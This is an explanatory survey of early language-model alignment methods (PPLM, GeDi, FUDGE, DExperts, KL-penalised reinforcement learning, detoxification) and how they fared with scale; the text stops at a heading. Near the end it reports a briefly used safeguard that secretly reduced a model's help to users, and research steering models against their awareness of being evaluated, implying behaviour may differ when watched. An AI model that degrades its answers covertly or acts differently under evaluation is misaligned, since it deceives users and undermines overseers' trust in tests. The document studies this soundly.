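# Early Language Model Alignment Techniques, 2019 to 2022, and Which of Them Survived Scaling

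## The models, the aims and what counts as survival

Language model alignment is the attempt to make a language model, a program that writes text, produce what its developers and users want and avoid what they do not want. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers proposed many ways to do this. Some methods steered the model as it wrote or screened its output, and others changed the model itself through further training. Most experiments used models that are tiny by 2026 standards. Some of the techniques are still in use, and better ways of doing the same job have replaced the others.

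### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call these scores logits. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 and which many of the early experiments used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and so produces 50,257 logits at each step. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

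p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁,x₂) · …

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). A model with no further training is called a base model.

Decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from a model's probabilities, can greatly affect the quality of the text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of a mock news story about unicorns in the Andes. When they searched for the most probable continuation, the output kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, and when they sampled from the full distribution, it turned into gibberish. They attributed the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together probable enough that a sampler often picks one. The common remedy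 at the time, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, so the size of the set varies with the context.

A third control, temperature, divides every logit by a number t before the softmax. If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent at t = 1, and 87, 12 and under 2 per cent at t = 0.5. Temperature therefore changes the output without changing the model. Several alignment techniques also work between the logits and the draw.

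The size of a model is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 came in four sizes, which OpenAI listed as 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion. OpenAI had first miscounted the two smallest as 117 and 345 million, and papers of the period often use those figures. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained it alongside seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and ran the same tests on all eight. An experiment like this, called a size series, can show how results change with size, which testing a single model can't.

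### Why nobody could simply ask

Researchers in 2019 could not rely on telling a model to be polite, because a base model continues text and treats an instruction as more text to continue. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is continuing the pattern that such a line would probably belong to on some random webpage.

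GPT-2 was harder to direct than GPT-3. OpenAI called it "chameleon-like" because it adopted the style and content of whatever opening the user supplied, and reported that even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. Users could influence the output this way but could hardly give the model instructions. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 also mostly lacked the ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues put its score on Natural Questions, a test of factual question answering, at 4 per cent. Across the models of different sizes that they trained themselves, the benefit of examples grew with model size, and grew faster than performance without examples.

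Size alone did not make language models good at following instructions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) still described coaxing GPT-3 with carefully engineered prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) traced the difficulty to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a webpage is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model further trained on human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

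A researcher in 2019 who wanted to control a model needed a target that did not depend on the model understanding a request. The practical choice was an attribute that a second program could score. A list of words was enough to score topic, and a small classifier trained on labelled examples was enough for sentiment. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used both in a method called PPLM, which steered the second-smallest GPT-2. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the ready-made score with one learned from human choices, but its first aims were just as narrow, namely to continue book excerpts with text that was cheerful or vividly descriptive. Toxicity also became a standard target. Models that learn from the web reproduce its insults, and *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) supplied 100,000 prompts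 for measuring how often they do.

These aims look modest now, but they are harder than they seem, because producing the attribute is only part of the task. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field that grew out of this work, defines the task as meeting a condition while keeping the text fluent, helpful and varied. One of its examples is an answer to a gardener, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow," which is on topic but not fluent.

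### The tilted distribution

Most of the techniques pursue both halves at once by aiming at the same kind of target: the base model's own distribution, tilted towards what is wanted. The simplest version comes from Bayes' rule. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a text x, and p(a|x) the probability, according to some classifier, that x has the attribute a. Then

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

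where ∝ means "proportional to": multiply the two for every text, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Suppose only two continuations are possible, a gloomy one that the base model writes 80 per cent of the time and a cheerful one that it writes 20 per cent of the time. The classifier gives them a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of being positive. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the tilted model writes the cheerful text 69 per cent of the time. An incoherent text full of happy words would gain little, since its p(x) is close to zero to begin with. As Dathathri and colleagues put it, a base model learns only p(x), and the classifier supplies the missing factor.

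The other version replaces the classifier with a reward r(x,y), a number for how good the response y is to the prompt x. Ziegler and colleagues write ρ for the original model and π for the new one, and give the optimal new model the form

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The constant β controls how strongly the reward affects the distribution. If the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability and β is 1, the second formula reduces to the first. Halving β squares the classifier's factor, which raises the probability of the cheerful text in the example above from 69 to 95 per cent. As β approaches zero, all the probability shifts to the text with the highest reward, and as β grows, the distribution approaches that of the original model.

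This second formula describes the model that maximizes a quantity a model can be trained to maximize, the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the new model and the old. KL divergence measures how surprising the new model's writing would be to someone who expected the old model's. It is the average, over texts that the new model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each text is under the new model than under the old. It is zero if the two models are identical. In the example it is 0.57 for the milder tilt and 1.35 for the stronger. For their cheerful continuations, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10, which over 24 tokens means that each token was typically about one and a half times as probable under the new model as under the old.

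The proof that the problem has this solution is short. Write the quantity to be maximised as the average, over the new model's texts, of r − β log(π/ρ). Let π* be the tilted distribution, and Z the sum that rescales it. Since r equals β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z, the whole expression becomes

−β · KL(π, π*) + β log Z

The last term does not depend on π, so the best π is the one with no divergence from π*, which is π* itself. A version of this argument still appears in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which is about agents built from models whose weights are inaccessible.

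Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained on reward alone, without the KL penalty, should eventually write the same highest-scoring text every time. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, although nobody wants a model that produces only one text.

The target is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because the rescaling runs over every possible text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are more than 10¹¹² continuations of 24 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal for a small model and a known reward by drawing many continuations and reweighting them, but this became impractical once the target lay far from the original model. The techniques therefore approximate the target, and they differ mainly in how they do it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish techniques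 that train the model's weights towards the target from those that leave the weights alone and change how the text is drawn. Filtering is the simplest technique of the second kind. It discards an unacceptable text and draws again. The second kind also includes PPLM and weighted decoding, which multiplies each next-token probability by a second score.

Their framework also separates two ways to fail. The target may be wrong, because the classifier or reward misses what people want, or the target may be right and the approximation poor. A larger model or a better algorithm can improve the approximation but can't fix a bad target. Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works mainly by bringing the model close to a target distribution, and that the reinforcement learning is almost incidental. They note that maximising reward without the penalty degrades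 the text, while other methods that minimise a divergence reach comparable results without reinforcement learning. If they are right, the same target could remain useful even if the algorithm for reaching it is replaced. They concede that the theory is preliminary and gives little help with practical settings. It also doesn't cover some techniques from the period, such as filtering the training data, which changes the base model itself.

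### Four outcomes and three kinds of failure

Survival here means only continued use, so a technique can survive without having solved the problem its inventors had in mind. A technique counts as kept if developers in 2025 and 2026 still use it much as its inventors proposed, and as kept in part if they use only some of its components. It counts as revived if people abandoned it and later took up the idea in another form, and as displaced if they gave it up because something else did the job better.

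People often say that the displaced techniques "did not scale", which can mean three different things. One is that the effect may have vanished in larger models, as when a method that cut toxic output in a small model did nothing in a large one. Showing this requires testing the method on models of several sizes, which much of the early work did not do. Ziegler and colleagues ran their main experiments at 774 million parameters, and GPT-3 was more than 200 times larger.

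A method may have become too expensive to run. Several extra passes through the model for every token are a nuisance with GPT-2, but a serious expense with a model that serves millions of people. A method may also have made models less capable. OpenAI observed in 2022 that techniques are less likely to be adopted if they make models worse at tasks people care about.

Or the technique may have become unnecessary. Once a model follows instructions, a user can ask for a cheerful tone instead of using a sentiment classifier, even if the classifier still works as well as before. This possibility is easy to overlook because unneeded methods and broken ones both fall out of use.

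### What laboratories leave out

Any history of these techniques is weakest on who uses which, because the leading laboratories publish only part of how they train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether a company discloses every stage of training, the objective at each stage and its measures against risks. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The indicators changed between the two years, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but some companies had clearly stopped publishing information they used to publish. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Training data was among the most opaque subjects, which is a problem here because several of the early techniques act on the data.

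Downloadable weights let outsiders test how a model behaves, but they do not include a record of how training produced that behavior. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models with downloadable weights and found none released with its full data recipe.

The gap between published methods and products also predates the recent secrecy. When OpenAI announced its instruction-following models in January 2022, it disclosed in a footnote that the versions on sale were trained with a slightly different method from the one in the accompanying paper. It promised to describe that method later.

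A developer's report of using a technique is therefore good evidence that it survived, but a technique's absence from a published report does not prove disuse. The omission is stronger evidence when the report describes training stage by stage than when it covers training in one paragraph. A verdict of "displaced" is best supported when a developer has named the method it now uses instead.

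## Steering a model with classifier gradients

PPLM, the Plug and Play Language Model, edits a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between the input text and the logits. Dathathri and colleagues developed it at Uber AI and published it in December 2019. It was appealing because it needed almost no training. Fine-tuning GPT-2 required another training run for each new topic or tone, whereas a PPLM user could attach a list of words, or a classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute, to a model that someone else had already trained. However, PPLM required extra computation when the model generated text. PPLM has fallen out of use, but activation editing has not, and a commercial model's safeguards included it in June 2026.

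### From classifier to token

Each layer of GPT-2 computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to give each a weight, then blends their values using those weights. Earlier text can affect later text only through these keys and values, which the program keeps in memory to avoid recomputing them. In the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, they total about 49,000 numbers per token.

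PPLM alters these stored numbers, a process that Dathathri and colleagues liken to "gradual reinterpretations of the past". To produce one token, the program does the following:

1. It runs the model forward over the text to get probabilities for the next token, and the word list or classifier turns the result into a score, log p(a|x), for the wanted attribute a.
2. It runs backward through the same computation to get the gradient, which gives, for every stored number, how much the score would change if that number changed slightly.
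3. It moves all the stored numbers a small step in the direction that raises the score. It then repeats the first three steps, for three updates in total when steering topic and ten when steering sentiment.
4. It runs the model forward once more with the edited numbers and draws a token from the ten most probable.

Then it starts again for the next token. If H stands for the stored keys and values, ΔH for the edit so far and g for the gradient of log p(a|H + ΔH), each update is

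ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

The step size α sets the strength of the steering, and setting it to zero leaves the original model unchanged. Dividing the gradient by its norm raised to the power γ controls how much the gradient's size affects the length of each step. With γ = 1, the setting used for sentiment, every step within a layer has the same length.

For a topic, the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the words on a list. The science list includes "atom", "gravity" and "telescope". If an update raises the chance that the next word is on the list from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, the score rises by log 5, or about 1.6. For sentiment, the score comes from a one-layer classifier that Dathathri and colleagues trained on labelled sentences from film reviews. The classifier takes the average of the model's final activations over the text, including a token that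 the program has not drawn yet. Because a gradient cannot pass through a random draw, they fed in a blend of all the candidate tokens, weighted by probability.

All of this raises only half of the target. The logarithm of the tilted distribution p(x) · p(a|x) is log p(x) + log p(a|x), and updates that raise the second term alone soon produce nonsense that scores well. PPLM has two devices to protect the first term. One is a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which counts against any edit that moves the next-token probabilities far from the unedited ones. The other acts after the edit and mixes the edited probabilities p̃ with the original p:

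new probability ∝ p̃^0.9 · p^0.1

If the edit raises a token's probability from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent and only one other token is possible, the mixture lowers it to 78 per cent, or to 59 per cent if the exponents are 0.8 and 0.2. A very low probability in the original model therefore still reduces a token's probability after the edit has made it likely.

These measures were not always enough. With the opening "The potato" and science as the topic, a moderate step size produced a plausible paragraph about plant genes, but a step size of 0.05 or more produced the word "experiment" over and over. Dathathri and colleagues could prevent this repetition by editing only for the first 20 tokens. For topics, they also limited the edits to the five most recent tokens, which made the text more fluent and took less computation.

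### What the gradient contributed

PPLM also ranks its output, a step that uses no gradients. It generates ten passages, discards the repetitive ones and keeps those with the highest attribute score. To separate the effect of ranking from that of the gradient edits, Dathathri and colleagues tested four variants. Each variant produced 420 passages on seven topics, using 20 openings, and 90 passages for sentiment, using 15 openings. Nine annotators compared the passages in pairs, marking either one, both or neither as showing the attribute, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

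| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Plain GPT-2 with ranking | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Edited activations | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Edited activations with ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the improvement came from the gradient. GPT-2 rarely produces text about religion or computers without steering, so ten ordinary samples seldom include a good one. The edits also raised the probability of related words that were not on the list. In one science passage, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any listed word did. Multiplying the probabilities of the listed words directly cannot have this effect, and in one comparison a simple version of weighted decoding was on topic 35.7 per cent of the time, while PPLM was on topic 47.8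 per cent of the time.

Editing activations showed less benefit for sentiment. Averaged over positive and negative text, it worked about as well as using a classifier to choose among ten unedited samples, which were much more fluent. Combining the two methods worked far better than either alone. Ranking did better on negative text because about 35 per cent of GPT-2's ordinary passages were already negative and the classifier could pick them out. It raised that share to 54.8 per cent, compared with 37.8 per cent for editing alone. Only 3.7 per cent of ordinary passages were positive, and editing raised that share to 41.5 per cent, compared with 28.1 per cent for ranking.

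A test on toxic text had a similarly mixed result. Another research team had found strings of text that provoked racist output from GPT-2, and PPLM cut the share of toxic output after these strings from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. With ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, the share fell from 10 to 6 per cent for "Asians" and from 12 to 4 for "Jews", but rose from 8 to 10 for "Blacks". The ordinary prompts are probably the better test, since the provoking strings depended on the exact behavior of the unedited model and almost any change to it might have stopped them from working.

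### The contest with reinforcement learning

Dathathri and colleagues also compared PPLM with a GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had tuned for positive text by reinforcement learning on human judgments. Annotators judged 84.4 per cent of PPLM's passages positive, against 13.3 per cent of the tuned model's. A reader in 2019 could have concluded from this that gradients were more promising than reinforcement learning.

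Each method supplied 45 passages, three for each of 15 openings. The margin of error on a sample this small is roughly 10 to 13 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. But the comparison was uneven because every PPLM passage was the best of ten according to PPLM's own sentiment classifier, while the rival's passages were not selected this way. Without ranking, PPLM scored 41.5 per cent on positive text in the four-variant test.

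The competing model was also tested on openings unlike those in its training. It had been trained to continue book excerpts, while the test openings were fragments such as "The potato" and "The year is 1910." Dathathri and colleagues list it at 345 million parameters, the same size as their own model. However, Ziegler and colleagues had released tuned weights only for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, not for the 774-million-parameter models in their main experiments. The competing model was therefore probably about a third of PPLM's size.

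The rival's score is also uncertain, although it clearly loses on either figure. The main table gives 13.3 per cent (6 of 45 passages), but a more detailed table in the appendix gives 26.7 per cent (12 of 45) for what should be the same measurement. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is half the higher one, and the main table averages the other methods over positive and negative text, so the rival's result may have been averaged with a zero for negative text, which it was not used to generate.

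An automatic check gave a different result. A separate sentiment classifier, which Dathathri and colleagues had trained on other film reviews, correctly labelled 77.8 per cent of the rival's passages as positive, compared with 78.8 per cent for PPLM over both sentiments. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a passage is to another language model, was 217 for the rival's text and 47 for PPLM's. The rival may have produced words that a classifier counts as positive in passages that people did not find positive, but the published numbers are not enough to tell.

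The experiment showed that PPLM with selection beat one small public model on unfamiliar openings. It did not test reinforcement learning with a larger model, with more suitable data or for a broader goal than cheerfulness. Ouyang and colleagues built their instruction-following models of 2022 with reinforcement learning, even though it had lost in this experiment, and standard practice later developed from their method.

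### Fifty times slower

PPLM's running time grows with the length of the text because it repeats the updates for every token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) timed it in *GeDi*, using the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL with ten updates per token. PPLM took 3.116 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unguided model. For a 256-token passage, that is about 13 minutes compared with 15 seconds.

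Krause and colleagues were presenting a faster method of their own, so they had an incentive to show PPLM at its slowest, but the ratio of 52 is unsurprising. Ten updates require ten forward and ten backward passes, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward one, which gives a factor of 30 before any overhead. With the three updates that sufficed for topics, the delay would be shorter but still severe. Ranking ten passages multiplies the computation again. By these figures, generating ten ordinary samples takes about a fifth as long as generating one passage steered for sentiment. Since the two approaches had similar average accuracy in the sentiment test, this further weakens the case for PPLM.

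There is no sign that the effect disappeared in the larger model. When Krause and colleagues had people rate continuations of book passages from GPT-2 XL, PPLM controlled the tone only slightly less well than their own method did. This result doesn't show what would happen in a model a hundred times larger, but the known difficulty is the amount of computation PPLM needs. PPLM also needs access to a model's internals, which customers who use a model through a paid interface do not have. Once models could follow a request for a cheerful answer, few people had a reason to accept either problem, so PPLM counts as displaced.

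### One direction for the whole text

Activation steering keeps the editing and drops the search. Where PPLM works out a new direction for every token, activation steering finds one direction in advance, the steering vector, and adds it to the activations throughout the text. The common way to compute the vector needs two sets of texts, one that shows a concept and one that does not. A researcher runs both through the model, records the activations at a chosen layer and subtracts one average from the other:

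v = average(h | concept present) − average(h | concept absent)

If one of the numbers in h averages 2.0 in texts about the sea and 0.5 in other texts, the corresponding entry of v is 1.5. As the model generates text, the program replaces h with h + c · v, where c sets the strength and a negative c suppresses the concept. This takes one addition per token at that layer and avoids the backward pass, which was PPLM's main source of extra computation. The method still has PPLM's main weakness, since too large a c ruins the text.

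A researcher can also take the direction from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large set. Many of these directions correspond to recognizable concepts, so a researcher can label one and add it to the activations like any other steering vector. Unlike taking a difference of averages, this method does not require choosing the concepts beforehand.

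In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues tested whether steering works better than prompting, which simply means asking the model to include a given concept. Their test data included instructions paired with both an ordinary response and one that worked in the concept, even at some cost to coherence. They scored steered responses on whether they included the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent. Prompting came first and fine-tuning second, while steering with sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

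In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this, arguing that the sparse autoencoders performed poorly because their directions were badly chosen. When they used labelled examples to select and label the directions, steering came close to AxBench's reference result for LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights. They also found that steering may not require the autoencoder to use very few directions at a time, contrary to an earlier result. These findings strengthen the case for sparse autoencoders but do less to change the practical choice, because even matching LoRA would leave steering behind prompting, and the need for labelled examples makes the method less convenient.

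Developers can therefore use prompts to do what PPLM was originally designed for. Steering can still influence things that a request does not affect, or that a developer does not want the user to see.

### Two days as a safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with hidden measures against people seeking its help to build rival frontier models, for example with training infrastructure or chip design. *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) preserves the wording of the system card, Anthropic's published description of the model's tests and safeguards. Requests about cybersecurity or biology would visibly fall back to another model. For requests about frontier AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would reduce its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" without telling the user.

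Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, after a massive negative reaction, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the change under June 11 and no longer contains the passage on steering vectors. A classifier now detects such requests. In Anthropic's own apps, it passes them to a Claude Opus model and notifies the user. For developers who use the API, it blocks them by default and returns a reason.

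The policy ended because of objections to its secrecy, so the reversal is not evidence that steering failed technically. According to the card, though, earlier prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what appeared to be distress in the model. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase those signs of distress. The card describes the mechanism only as "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities, which could mean any of the three methods. Anthropic did announce steering vectors as one possible method, but the published wording doesn't show how much the safeguard relied on them during those two days.

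They do not appear to have returned in later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, describes safeguards that are again classifiers, which trigger a fallback or end the conversation. It also reports that Anthropic tested a fallback to Claude Opus 5 for requests about AI research and development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology in the next version, but this leaves open how that model handles requests about AI development.

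Anthropic uses steering when it tests its models. For the Fable 5 card, its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, partly to check how far they could trust their alignment tests. In coding tasks, they also steered against the model's awareness that its work would be graded, which changed how it communicated. Prompting is a poor substitute because telling a model that nobody is testing it may well make it suspect a test. Judged by continued use, activation editing has been revived, mainly as a research tool.

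## Reweighting the next token

Weighted decoding changes only how the next token is drawn from a model's finished logits, so it needs neither gradients nor access to the model's internals. PPLM, by contrast, changes the model's activations before the logits exist. The best-known weighted decoding methods, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, appeared in 2020 and 2021. Prompting has replaced them, along with PPLM, for controlling tone and toxicity. But researchers still combine logits the way DExperts does, and commercial products use a strict form of weighted decoding.

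GeDi and FUDGE apply Bayes' rule to one token at a time. If x₁…xₜ is the text up to and including a candidate token xₜ, then

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · p(a | x₁…xₜ)

The base model gives the probability of each candidate token. The other factor, the probability that the text has attribute a once that candidate is added, takes a lot of computation. An ordinary classifier has to process the text once for each candidate, which means 50,257 passes per generated token with GPT-2's vocabulary.

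### Cheaper classifiers

GeDi, which Krause and colleagues developed at Salesforce Research, uses a language model as the classifier. For sentiment, they fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on film reviews, each with a label in front that marked it as positive or negative. This produced a class-conditional language model, which predicts how a review with a given label will continue. To steer another model, the program runs this guide with the wanted label c and with the opposite label c̄, then compares the results:

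P(c | x₁…xₜ) = P(c) · P(x₁…xₜ | c) / [P(c) · P(x₁…xₜ | c) + P(c̄) · P(x₁…xₜ | c̄)]

Suppose the two labels are equally likely so far, and the guide gives "wonderful" a probability of 2 per cent after the positive label and 0.5 per cent after the negative one. If "wonderful" comes next, the text has an 80 per cent chance of being positive (2 / (2 + 0.5)).

A language model computes logits for its whole vocabulary in a single pass, so the guide can score all 50,257 candidate tokens in two passes instead of using a separate pass for each. The two passes run in parallel and reuse the guide's stored keys and values. The guide is less than a quarter of the size of GPT-2 XL, the model it steered. Generation took 0.095 seconds per token, about one and a half times as long as GPT-2 XL alone and one thirtieth as long as PPLM.

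The comparison between labels also removes what the two kinds of review have in common. A word like "cinematic" is probable after either label, so the comparison does not make it more likely. When Krause and colleagues had the positive guide continue book passages by itself, raters said that 61 per cent of the continuations resembled film reviews, compared with 2 per cent when the same guide steered GPT-2 XL.

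*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) uses a small, ordinary classifier that reads an unfinished text and estimates whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. To train it, Yang and Klein cut each labelled text after every token and gave each fragment the label of the whole text, so a formal letter of 100 tokens supplies 100 training examples. During generation, the classifier scores only the base model's 200 most probable next tokens.

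Looking ahead helps when the choice of token affects what can follow. In one test, FUDGE had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "fear", with the rhyme on the tenth syllable. After seven syllables it could have produced "clear", but it produced "pretty" first, so that "clear" fell on the tenth. FUDGE met the requirements for metre, rhyme and sentence ending in 44 per cent of couplets, compared with 21 per cent for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM. (Shakespeare's own lines scored 45 per cent, because the automatic checker did not recognize his pronunciation or looser rhymes.) On PPLM's topic task, human raters judged 74 per cent of FUDGE's passages to be on topic, compared with 45 per cent for PPLM without its ranking step. FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate the 420 passages, and PPLM took a few hours.

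### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the classifier altogether. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on harmless online comments, as the expert, and another on toxic comments, as the anti-expert. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the new probabilities are

softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

which is the same as

new probability ∝ p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

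With α = 2, the setting used for toxicity, a token three times as probable under the expert as under the anti-expert has its base probability multiplied by nine before rescaling.

They measured toxicity as RealToxicityPrompts did. The model writes 25 continuations of each opening, and Perspective API, a commercial classifier that Jigsaw trained on online comments, estimates the probability that each one is toxic. The toxicity measure is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. They used only harmless openings, and the base model was the 774-million-parameter GPT-2.

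| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

PPLM's near-total failure is probably due in part to its settings, since it did much better when other researchers used it. The comparison with GeDi is more informative. DExperts produced fewer toxic continuations than GeDi and reduced fluency far less.

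DExperts also needed only about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor to match GeDi's toxicity score. Experts made from the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity as much as large ones did, though the text was slightly less fluent. A small model could therefore steer a larger one, and later researchers made more use of this finding than of the detoxification itself.

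### What the exponent does

GeDi and DExperts both have a setting for strength. In GeDi it is an exponent ω on the classifier's probability:

new probability ∝ p · P(c | x₁…xₜ)^ω

The table below shows what an exponent does when there are only three possible tokens.

| Token | Base probability | Classifier score | Exponent 1 | Exponent 3 | Exponent 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
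| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

At exponent 1 the products are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum, 0.39, gives the new probabilities. Token A, the base model's most probable token, falls from 60 to 15 per cent, which is what Bayes' rule requires if the classifier is right. At exponent 3, A's probability is close to zero. At exponent 30, the base model's probabilities have little effect, and C beats B easily even though the base model gives B three times the probability of C and the classifier scores the two almost equally.

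The damage is worse with a real vocabulary. Suppose C is not one token but a thousand, each with a base probability of 0.01 per cent and a score of 0.90. The arithmetic is unchanged, so at exponent 30 the program draws one of these tokens 92 per cent of the time, and most of them would make no sense in context. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by removing the base model's unlikely tokens before adding the experts. FUDGE's limit of 200 candidates has a similar effect. Yang and Klein also left the exponent at 1, because any other value departs from Bayes' rule.

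Krause and colleagues used an exponent of 30, which was less extreme than it looks here because they averaged the guide's log-probabilities over the length of the text before comparing the labels. In a long passage, a single token therefore barely changes the score. If two candidates score 0.52 and 0.50, an exponent of 30 favours the higher by a factor of only about 3.2. The toxicity guide could not assign a high probability to a text being harmless until the text had ended, which is probably why some passages stopped mid-sentence under strong control. They fixed this by adding a bias towards classifying text as harmless.

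### Toxicity scores and their side effects

A lower toxicity score is useful only if people also find the text less toxic and the model can still write about the same subjects. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested for both at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They filtered its training data, screened its output and applied PPLM, separately and in combination. With all three combined, the share of harmless openings that led to a toxic continuation fell from 44 to 1 per cent.

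Human raters' average toxicity ratings fell roughly in step with Perspective's scores. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the most strictly filtered training data, 30 per cent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore remove mentions of gay people but very little abuse.

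Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The decline was larger for sentences about actresses than about actors, for sentences about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with white Americans.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 to test GeDi, PPLM, output filtering and further training on harmless text. They measured perplexity on human-written tweets, where higher perplexity means the model assigns the text a lower probability. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. They also compared pairs of tweets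 with the same meaning, one in African-American English and one in white-aligned English. Unmodified GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African-American English versions, and this ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased GeDi's exponent.

That last number overstates the practical harm. Perplexity becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to even a few words in a text. At GeDi's usual exponent of 30 it was close to infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main perplexity comparison. Their human test is better evidence. Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations of 50 openings in each dialect with those from plain GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but more than 80 per cent of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant to the opening than GPT-2's. Raters preferred GeDi for relevance only half as often when the opening was in African-American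 English as when it was in white-aligned English.

Welbl and colleagues, by contrast, found little change in how grammatical, comprehensible or consistent the text was. They did not test GeDi, and their raters judged texts one at a time, which makes small losses harder to detect than comparing texts directly. But both papers trace the bias to the classifier. Xu and colleagues point out that toxicity datasets label African-American English and mentions of minorities as toxic too often, partly because annotators misread the dialect and partly because much real abuse targets these groups. A classifier trained on such labels steers the model toward the wrong target, and a higher exponent makes the bias worse.

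### Asking instead

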